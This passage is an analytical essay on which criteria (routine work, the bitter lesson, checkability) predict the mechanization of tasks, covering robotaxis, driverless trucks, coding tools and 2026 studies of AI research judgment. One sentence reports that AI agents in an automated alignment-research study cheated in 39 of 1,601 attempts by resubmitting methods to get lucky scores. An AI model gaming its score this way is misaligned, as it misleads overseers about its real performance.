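Economists have applied a similar criterion to work in general. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is one such task. A task is non-routine if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them as code. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can read a scrawled cheque, but they can't state the rules they use to recognize the letters.

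Glass and colleagues had also used the word "non-routine", but they meant work that takes thought. Deriving a gradient by hand takes concentration, so it is non-routine in their sense, but it is routine in the economists' sense because the chain rule is an explicit rule.

Autor and colleagues reasoned that as computers got cheaper, firms would give them routine tasks and people would do more non-routine ones. To test this, they combined US job descriptions with employment data from 1960 to 1998 and scored each kind of work on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. By 1998, routine cognitive work, such as record-keeping, had fallen to 44.4. Non-routine analytic work had risen to 58.7, and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, to 62.2. The shifts were largest in industries that computerized fastest, and small in the 1960s, before computers were common.

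The criterion therefore suited the computers of those decades. But non-routine manual work, such as truck driving, fell to 41.3 even though computers could do little of it, so a kind of work can decline for reasons other than mechanization.

#### How the examples fared

The paper's examples of non-routine tasks have held up less well. Banks were using neural networks to read some handwritten cheques by the late 1990s, and language models now draft legal documents. The best-documented change is in driving a car through city traffic.

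The self-driving car company Waymo was running driverless services in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Using a state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's remote staff still assisted its cars 161,824 times in California that quarter, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles.

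Autor and colleagues wrote only that such skills could not "at present" be reduced to rules. A footnote mentioned neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part in computerization. Programmers train these networks on examples of roads, cars and pedestrians, so nobody has to write down the rules a driver uses to recognize a cyclist. The criterion described what people could program by hand, so it stopped working as a forecast once programs could also be made by training.

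Truck driving, which the paper also listed as non-routine, is at a much earlier stage. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that trucks from the company Aurora drove more than half a million miles autonomously between April 2025 and September 2026, and run with nobody at the wheel. If a full-time long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, that is the work of three or four people, out of about 3.5 million truck drivers in the US.

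This order surprised people in the industry. Paxton (2026) recalls in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that highways initially seemed easier to automate than city streets, because the task is mostly to follow a known road. But a truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop, so a mistake is more likely to be catastrophic. A broken-down truck can also block several lanes, and the law requires warning devices on the road, which a driverless truck can't put out. The law also affects timing more directly. California issued its first permits for testing driverless trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

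Companies can also change the task to suit the machine. Autor and colleagues cited the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Kodiak, another trucking company, made progress partly by choosing an easier version of the job, like the firms that changed their payroll procedures to fit a standard package. It moved from interstate highways to hauling sand for oil wells in more controlled surroundings. By April 2026 it was carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with a safety observer in the cab.

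### The bitter lesson

Another criterion is the kind of method researchers use. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. The lesson is bitter because researchers tend to prefer the knowledge-based methods.

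Sutton described a recurring pattern in which researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how humans understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

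The cause, on this account, is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a hand-built chess program has a rating of 2,000 and gains nothing from faster machines, while a search program starts at 1,700 and gains 60 points each time computing power doubles. The search program catches up after five doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, that takes ten years. At 30 points per doubling, it would take twenty. Using the bitter lesson to predict a date therefore requires knowing the size of the gap and how quickly the general method improves with computation.

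Sutton and Brooks drew opposite conclusions from a similar observation. Brooks thought software would stay hard because much of its complexity is arbitrary, with no unifying principles that would let programmers simplify it. Sutton also called the complexity of the outside world arbitrary and endless, but concluded that people should stop trying to build it into programs and let search and learning capture it. They disagreed partly because they were considering different tasks. Sutton wanted methods that find good approximations, which are enough for recognizing a cyclist, but a payroll program has to apply the overtime rules exactly.

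The lesson is harder to apply to cases that are still undecided. Sutton called language models a "dead end" in 2025, according to a Fortune (2025) article on Karpathy, though they might seem to be a clear example of what the lesson recommends because they learn from vast amounts of text and computation. If people who accept the lesson can disagree about whether the most heavily funded method in AI fits it, it is a loose guide to what will succeed next.

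### Checkability

In 2025, two AI researchers proposed that the best predictor of whether a task will be mechanized is how easily a machine can check the result. *Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) argues that someone predicting in the 1980s which jobs computers would affect should have asked whether people could specify the work as a simple procedure. With trained networks, the question is instead whether a program can practise the work. To do so, it must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each one.

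Some tasks take much longer to do than to check, which Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, called the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Wei pointed out that other tasks have no such asymmetry, or have the reverse. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but would take years to test.

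Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that matter: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size has all five, and it is the kind of problem on which AlphaEvolve did well.

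A quick check can make an unreliable program useful. Suppose a program solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If each check takes one second, checking all 500 answers takes about eight minutes. Without a check, there is no way to tell the 5 or so correct answers from the 495 wrong ones, so the program can't learn from its successes either.

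*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which can generate and check repeatedly until the result is satisfactory. Unit tests check code, a proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof, and a click shows whether a web address is real. A proof assistant could check the seL4 kernel's proof from the start, so by this criterion, writing that proof was already a good candidate for mechanization while people were still doing it by hand.

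People can also make a task easier to check by preparing the check in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. That preparation can be the difficult part. Verification might prove harder than training the models, according to a reply to Karpathy published by O'Reilly. The benchmark for the AI-written kernel was easy to run but a poor check, since the kernel passed with only 0.3% of its output filled in.

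This gives some support to Brooks's claim about clients. A client who doesn't know what to ask for can't write a test for it either, so testing becomes possible only after the work that Brooks considered hardest.

#### Several ways to be hard to check

Hard-to-verify tasks differ widely. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares splitting tasks into easy and hard to verify to splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One comment on it expects machines to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds. That seems reasonable, since money and faster machines can reduce the expense but can't make people agree on what a good essay is.

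A crash is easy to detect, but safe driving is hard to verify because the worst crashes are rare. To be 95% confident that its vehicles cause a certain kind of serious crash less than once per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one. If the true rate were that high or higher, the chance of seeing no such crash over that distance would be at most e⁻³, or about 5%. Waymo now adds 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it would need a year and a half. At the pace of its first 17 months, Aurora would need about 850 years. Simulations and records of minor collisions can give evidence sooner, but the calculation suggests one reason driverless trucks are further behind than cars.

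### The criteria compared

The table applies each criterion to the three machine learning cases and shows what someone should have expected before the tools came into general use.

| Criterion | Deriving gradients | Choosing hyperparameters | Designing architectures | Order or timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's three properties | Yes; few kinds of operation, known methods, explicit rules | No; many methods, but no rules that give good values | No; too many possible designs and no rules for choosing | Order only |
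| Routine work | Yes; the chain rule is explicit | No; experts rely on unwritten rules of thumb | No | Order only |
| The bitter lesson | Unclear | Yes; search should overtake experts | Yes, eventually | Timing, if one knows how fast the method gains from computation |
| Checkability | Yes; a check takes an extra run or two of the model | Yes, but each check is a training run | Yes, but small tests may mislead about large models | Order only |

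The criteria based on rules identified the gradient but missed the other two. These criteria would have been right if hand-written rules had remained the only way to mechanize a task. Programs for tuning did not need an expert's rules of thumb, because they could try settings and measure the results.

The bitter lesson fits hyperparameter tuning well, since programs beat a careful expert by trying more settings. The evidence from architectures is mixed. Programs now find better variants of known layers, but people designed the transformer. Sutton could reply that the transformer succeeded because it makes good use of computation, but that doesn't predict whether a person or a program would design it.

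Gradients fit the lesson poorly. Numerical differentiation, which relied on sheer computation, lost to reverse mode, which depends on a human insight about the order in which to apply the chain rule. But reverse mode is also a general method that made larger models practical, so a supporter could count it as a success for the lesson. The table therefore has "unclear" in this cell.

Checkability fits all three cases and puts them in roughly the right order. A finite-difference check of one gradient entry usually takes seconds, while testing a hyperparameter setting requires a training run. With Karpathy's five-minute runs, 500 attempts take about 42 hours one after another, but with three-week runs they would take almost 29 years. Testing a new architecture also requires training, usually at several sizes, and a person or program must first write the code. The resulting score is also less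 reliable, since Yang and colleagues found that a different random seed could change the ranking of designs considerably.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three cases have only six possible orders, and a criterion with no merit would have a one-in-six chance of getting the order right. Karpathy and Wei were also writing in 2025, when most of the results were known. Brooks published his three properties before any of these tools was in wide use, so he took a greater risk of being wrong.

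#### A task that was ready for decades

All the criteria are poor at predicting when a task will be mechanized, and gradients are the worst case. Researchers could derive gradients by explicit rules and easily check them with finite differences, yet machine learning took about forty years to make general use of the efficient method for computing them. We can tell from the features of the task that a machine could have done the work, but not whether researchers had heard of the tools or whether the time saved would have justified the effort of adopting them.

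With driving, the law and the consequences of accidents also contribute to the gap between possible and actual use. A forecast of when people will stop doing a task therefore has to cover both when a machine can do it and how quickly people will let it.

#### Progress without a cheap score

Language models pose the opposite problem for checkability as a predictor of mechanization. They learned to write essays, letters and summaries fluently, although no program can quickly and reliably tell a good essay from a mediocre one. Wei cited essays as something that can take longer to check than to write, because somebody has to verify every statement.

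Karpathy allowed that a machine may learn a skill whose results can't be checked, either by imitating people or because what it learned on other tasks happens to transfer. He considered both routes less dependable, and expected creative and strategic tasks to lag behind mathematics and code.

If machines learn a task by imitation, the number of existing examples may be a separate predictor of mechanization. Founder Collective, an investment firm, attributes to Wei a list of signs of fast progress that includes abundant data, a digital task and a single measure of success. It gives the example of translation. Machines translate well between the most widely used languages, but Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and Canada, has too little text for them to learn from. The task is the same in both cases, so the supply of examples probably accounts for much of the difference. It could also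 help explain why essays were mechanized before other work that is equally hard to score.

### Is checkability also a label applied afterwards?

One clear advantage of checkability over the label "accidental" is that people can measure it before a tool exists, by timing a check, counting how many checks can run at once, and seeing how often two independent judges agree. A task's score on these measures doesn't change merely because a machine has learned to do the task.

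But a supporter of the verifier's law could explain away any result that seems to contradict it. The law applies only to tasks that are possible to solve, so the supporter could call any checkable task that resists AI impossible. For example, multiplication confirms the factors of a very large number almost at once, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find them. If a machine masters a task that is hard to check, the supporter can attribute this to imitation. And a task that seemed uncheckable can become checkable once somebody has written good tests for it.

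Essay writing shows how easily a task can be redefined as checkable after it has been mechanized. Language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing texts, and a program can score those predictions automatically, so someone could now argue that writing was checkable all along. But the score measures how well a model predicts text, not how good an essay is, and few people would have called essays checkable on this basis before language models succeeded. Changing the measure afterward is like reclassifying algorithms as accidental complexity once machines can devise them.

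The evidence for the law also suffers from selection bias. Wei supports it by observing that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but adds that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Suppose AI masters half of 50 checkable tasks and half of 50 uncheckable ones. If researchers have built benchmarks for 40 of the checkable tasks and only 4 of the uncheckable ones, AI will probably have solved about 20 of the first group and 2 of the second. About 91% of the solved benchmarks would then be for checkable tasks, even though checkability made no difference to success.

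The remedy is to choose the measure and the list of tasks in advance, including tasks that have no benchmark. Before anyone sees which steps the tools of 2030 take over, the observers in the trial described earlier could record how long each step of a project takes to check and whether two experts agree on the result. If the hours saved are unrelated to those records, checkability has failed as a predictor.

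Wei predicted that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years", which is close to a forecast of this kind. To make it one, someone would have to name the problems, set a date, and decide before that date which of them count as solvable.

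## Is research judgment the next part to be mechanized?

Once language models could write whole programs, many writers on software went back to Brooks's distinction. In 2025 and 2026 they commonly argued that the models remove accidental work, while requirements, design and accountability are essential and stay with people. Many programmers of the early 1950s drew a similar line shortly before FORTRAN moved it. So it is best to read each new claim as a prediction made at a particular time, and to ask whether its author had evidence or only applied Brooks's labels.

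### Where programmers drew the line in 2026

In *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett (2026) accepted Brooks's argument and concluded that language models can't bring a tenfold gain. Bennett, who mostly builds web applications, suspected that in many mature areas of programming, even removing all the remaining accidental difficulty would not double productivity. The case rests partly on a scheduling rule from *The Mythical Man-Month*, which gives coding only one-sixth of a project's time. Under that rule, a tool that made coding instantaneous would make the project only 1.2 times as fast.

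That calculation assumes the tool can help only with coding. Brooks's rule gave a third of the time to planning and half to testing, and his 1986 definition counts as accidental any testing of whether the code faithfully represents the design. If all the testing were of that kind, the accidental share would be two-thirds and the bound would be 3.

Bennett also cites other people's measurements. CircleCI, a company that builds and tests software automatically for its customers, reported in 2026 that most teams saw little or no increase in throughput. Only 70.8% of attempts to merge changes into the main version of a program succeeded, below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. For a team that merges five changes a day, a fall from 90% to 70% means three failures every two days instead of one. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that teams using AI delivered faster but had to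 repair more failures. Bennett distrusts DORA's productivity figures because they are self-reported by programmers. In an early 2025 study by the evaluation group METR, developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

These figures are good evidence that most teams had not gained tenfold by early 2026. They are weaker evidence about which work is essential, because repairing a broken build is accidental work by almost any definition. The bottleneck may have moved from one accidental step to another, and a later tool could remove the new one.

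Bennett says the skeptics would be proved wrong if tools consistently made programmers at least ten times as productive and wrote all or nearly all of their code. Bennett sets no deadline, and the second condition can be met without the first. Wes McKinney, who created the data analysis library pandas, "basically" no longer writes code by hand, but still finds that design, product scope and taste limit what a project can achieve.

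McKinney's evidence is personal experience with two projects, in which coding agents began to struggle as the code approached 100,000 lines because earlier agents had filled it with needless complexity. This is a new kind of accidental difficulty, which the tool itself produces. McKinney granted that such problems "may look charmingly quaint in two years", so that part of the claim can be tested by about 2028. There is no similar date for testing the claim that even a flawless coding agent would leave people to work out what to build.

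Academic papers have taken the same position with less evidence. Peng and Wang argued in *Code Digital Twin* (2025) that language models leave Brooks's essential complexity largely unchanged because they can't reliably recover tacit knowledge, such as the reasons for an old design decision. They propose a system that would extract this knowledge from code, documents and discussions and supply it to the models. If the system worked, models could do some of the work that Peng and Wang call essential, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that no tool can eliminate it.

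*The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, August 2026) argues that the better AI becomes at generating software, the more the result depends on specifications written by people. The paper has no original data, and one result it cites partly counts against its argument. In a study of regulatory compliance, GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it received whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. People had to supply the context, but the model then did much of the interpretation.

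*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) analyses talks, interviews and posts by prominent AI researchers and programmers, along with published research. It concludes that engineers will spend more time stating what they want, checking what agents produce and taking responsibility for it. De La Cruz treats the public statements as evidence of how people interpret the change, not of what the tools can do.

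People may well remain accountable whatever tools they use, since a company can always require a person to answer for a machine's work. But accountability takes time only because a careful person checks the work before accepting responsibility, and machines can do some of that checking.

### Evidence that machines have reached judgment

The opposite view is that AI is already taking over the part of the work that Brooks's followers reserve for people. In research, that part is usually called taste, which *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defines as "the set of intuitions and good judgment guiding a researcher's decisions". The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* says that its author had expected taste to be the hardest ability for AI to replace, but reconsidered after Anthropic compared the next steps that researchers and AI models proposed in real research sessions.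 According to the post, the model's step was better in 50% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. How much these figures show depends on who judged the steps. Choosing the next step is also a smaller decision than choosing what to study.

#### Experiments on a given problem

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It tests only the last two, using eight unpublished problems typical of advanced AI research. The model being tested designs each experiment, and a coding agent, the same one for every model, carries it out and reports the result. This separates the model's choices from its coding skill. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours in total.

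Sherburn measures taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best human expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each problem, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt on each one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average.

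This is the best evidence so far that machines have taken over some research judgment. If a model merely tried more experiments than the experts did, it would use more computing, which would worsen its multiplier.

The pace of improvement is less certain. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But measured by the final score, performance still doubles only about every 14.6 months. One possible explanation is that extra computing adds little near the end of a run. If each doubling of computing adds two points, a model that finishes four points ahead of the expert needed only a quarter of the expert's computing to match the expert's score, so a small lead in points becomes a multiplier of 4.

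#### Methods for ten known failures

The other main success comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, checked the score and tried again.

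Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 25%, while one that closed 60%, 60% and 0% would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly weakened the model's general abilities.

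For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The best AI method was also the best of roughly 150, while people supplied about four ideas per failure. If the scores of human and AI ideas followed the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1. The agents could therefore win by trying more methods, without having better judgment.

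A second comparison is more relevant to judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents could abandon a human idea after a fair trial, and both groups read the same literature. Perhaps the starting point mattered little because each attempt required so few resources. The agents also explored few new approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from earlier published work.

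People had also chosen the benchmarks before the agents began. This choice was important because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to new tests. People had to protect the score from cheating too. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance.

### Judging research without a score

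The results are much worse when a model has to judge an idea without trying it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one to the other. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

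With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance.

The human figure warrants as much caution, because the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of clear cases. Of the disagreements discussed, 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal, and 21% from valuing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The schedule allowed six minutes per proposal before the discussions, which supports an online commenter on *TASTE* who doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Taste in research proposals may be real but limited to clear cases, or six minutes may be too short to exercise it.

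Judgments that match the experts' may also be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The human proposals they were modelled on each called for one or two researchers for four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that size, carrying out the 50 proposals in the benchmark would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

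#### Whole projects

Other studies gave models an entire piece of work to do and had people judge the results. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a newsletter article, describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original researchers scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6 by the standard for publication, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what would be publishable, recovered badly from dead ends and responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design.

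Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. But the agents made the kind of mistakes one would expect from poor judgment, and another run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reproduced nearly all of them.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work. The first round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring guide.

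A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

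An average of 82% with no task up to standard means the models do most of a job but leave something an employee has to fix. If the two rounds used comparable scoring, the best score rose 17 points in a month, so these failures may not last long.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised Claude's work.

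A weakness of the ratings is that models made them, and Hong found that models favour their own output. A rater with that bias might credit Claude with leading work that a person had directed. But if Anthropic used the same method for both months, bias alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

The percentage alone doesn't show how people's work has changed. Suppose a company has 100 projects, all led by people. If Claude takes over 26 of them, it leads 26% of the projects and has replaced human judgment on about a quarter of them. But Claude also leads about 26% (35 of 135) if people keep all 100 and it starts 35 new ones that nobody had time for, which replaces no human judgment.

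A fixed list of tasks would help to tell these cases apart. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way to track the automation of AI research. Its name comes from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. With such a list, researchers could ask every six months who leads each task, without new projects changing the total.

### Why the results can all be true

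The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they gave the models different kinds of work.

| Study | What the AI had to do | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Find a training method for a known failure | A benchmark score after every attempt | Beat the best human ideas |
| Sherburn | Design experiments on a given problem | The result of every experiment | Best model beat the best experts |
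| Kirgis and colleagues | Turn a research question into a publishable paper | Results of experiments, but no score for the paper | Clear rejections |
| Hong | Complete a research group's everyday tasks | No automatic score | No task up to staff standard |
| Baig and colleagues | Choose the better of two proposals | None | At or near chance |

The AI did well when people had set both the problem and a measure of success, but badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave it a question and left it to decide what would count as a good result. This is what we would expect if checkability is the criterion.

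The studies also differ in other ways that might explain the pattern. Kirgis and colleagues tested older models than Sherburn's best one, and writing a paper takes more steps than designing an experiment. Model age may not be the whole explanation, since models released after Fable 5 did no better on TASTE. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same research question twice, once with an automatic score and once without. If the results were equally good, the lack of a score would not be the cause.

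Even the successes differ in how much judgment they mechanized. Like earlier programs for tuning hyperparameters, Chen and colleagues' agents largely used many quick trials in place of judgment about which method to try. Sherburn's best model needed fewer computing hours than the experts, so it must have chosen its experiments well. Designing such experiments was essential work by Brooks's test of thinking, and a machine now does it better than the experts in the study.

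As far as anyone has measured, choosing what to study has not yet been mechanized. That fits Brooks's view that deciding what to build is the hardest part of making software and, so far, Bennett's and McKinney's position. But the evidence covers only models available up to November 2026, and the shortage of easily obtained feedback need not be permanent. Forecasting which experiments will succeed, a research direction Chen and colleagues suggest, could supply some of that feedback.

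### What each side should expect by the end of 2027

People who think judgment will stay with researchers and programmers and people who think machines are taking it over can both state their views as forecasts. The table proposes four tests for December 2027. The thresholds are a matter of choice, but both sides would have to agree on them before seeing any results.

| Test | Result against the view that judgment stays with people | Result against the view that machines are taking it over |
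|---|---|---|
| Teams build the same web applications with and without AI, counting review and repair | Teams with AI take less than half as long | AI writes nearly all the code, but the teams are less than twice as fast |
| Experts and models choose between small research proposals, and researchers then carry out both | Models pick the more fruitful proposal as often as experts do | Experts do better by at least 10 percentage points |
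| Agents receive the questions of ten unpublished papers | At least five of their papers score 4 out of 6 or higher | At most one does |
| Models attempt Epoch's staff tasks | One model meets the employee standard on most of them | No model meets it on more than one |

The web application test addresses Bennett's suspicion that mature fields can't achieve even a twofold gain. A threefold gain would refute that suspicion but not Brooks's bound of ten, so the two need separate scores. The teams should also record how long they spend deciding what to build. If that time doesn't fall, the test won't have refuted the claim about requirements, even if the rest of the work becomes much faster.

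If experiments took days instead of months, it would be practical to carry out both research proposals in each pair. About 400 pairs would be enough, since chance would then move each side's percentage by only about five points either way. The judges should not know who preferred which proposal. This test would measure whether a choice was right, which agreement among experts can't do. If the experts themselves scored near 50%, the result would not count against either side, but it would suggest that research taste predicts much less than researchers believe.

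For the unpublished papers, independent reviewers should score the agents' work together with papers by people, without knowing which is which. That would remove the worry that the original researchers favour their own answers.

If Sherburn's multiplier keeps doubling every 3 months, it will rise from 2.3 in October 2026 to about 37 in October 2027. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, it would reach only about 4. The uncertainty range for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months. Even a 5-month doubling time would bring the multiplier to about 12 by October 2027, so a lower figure would mean that the rapid growth had not continued.

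Anthropic's estimate implies an even earlier date. In February 2026 the odds that Claude led a given piece of work were at most 1 to 99, and by August they were about 1 to 3, a share of about 26%. If the odds grow by the same factor again, Claude will lead more than 90% of the work by February 2027. Two estimates are too few to establish a trend, and growth of this kind often slows when only the hardest work remains. If the share is still near 26% in February 2027, that would suggest Claude had taken over only the work that was easy to hand over.

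Hong and colleagues recount that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had tried to automate his own job the previous February. The AI failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.
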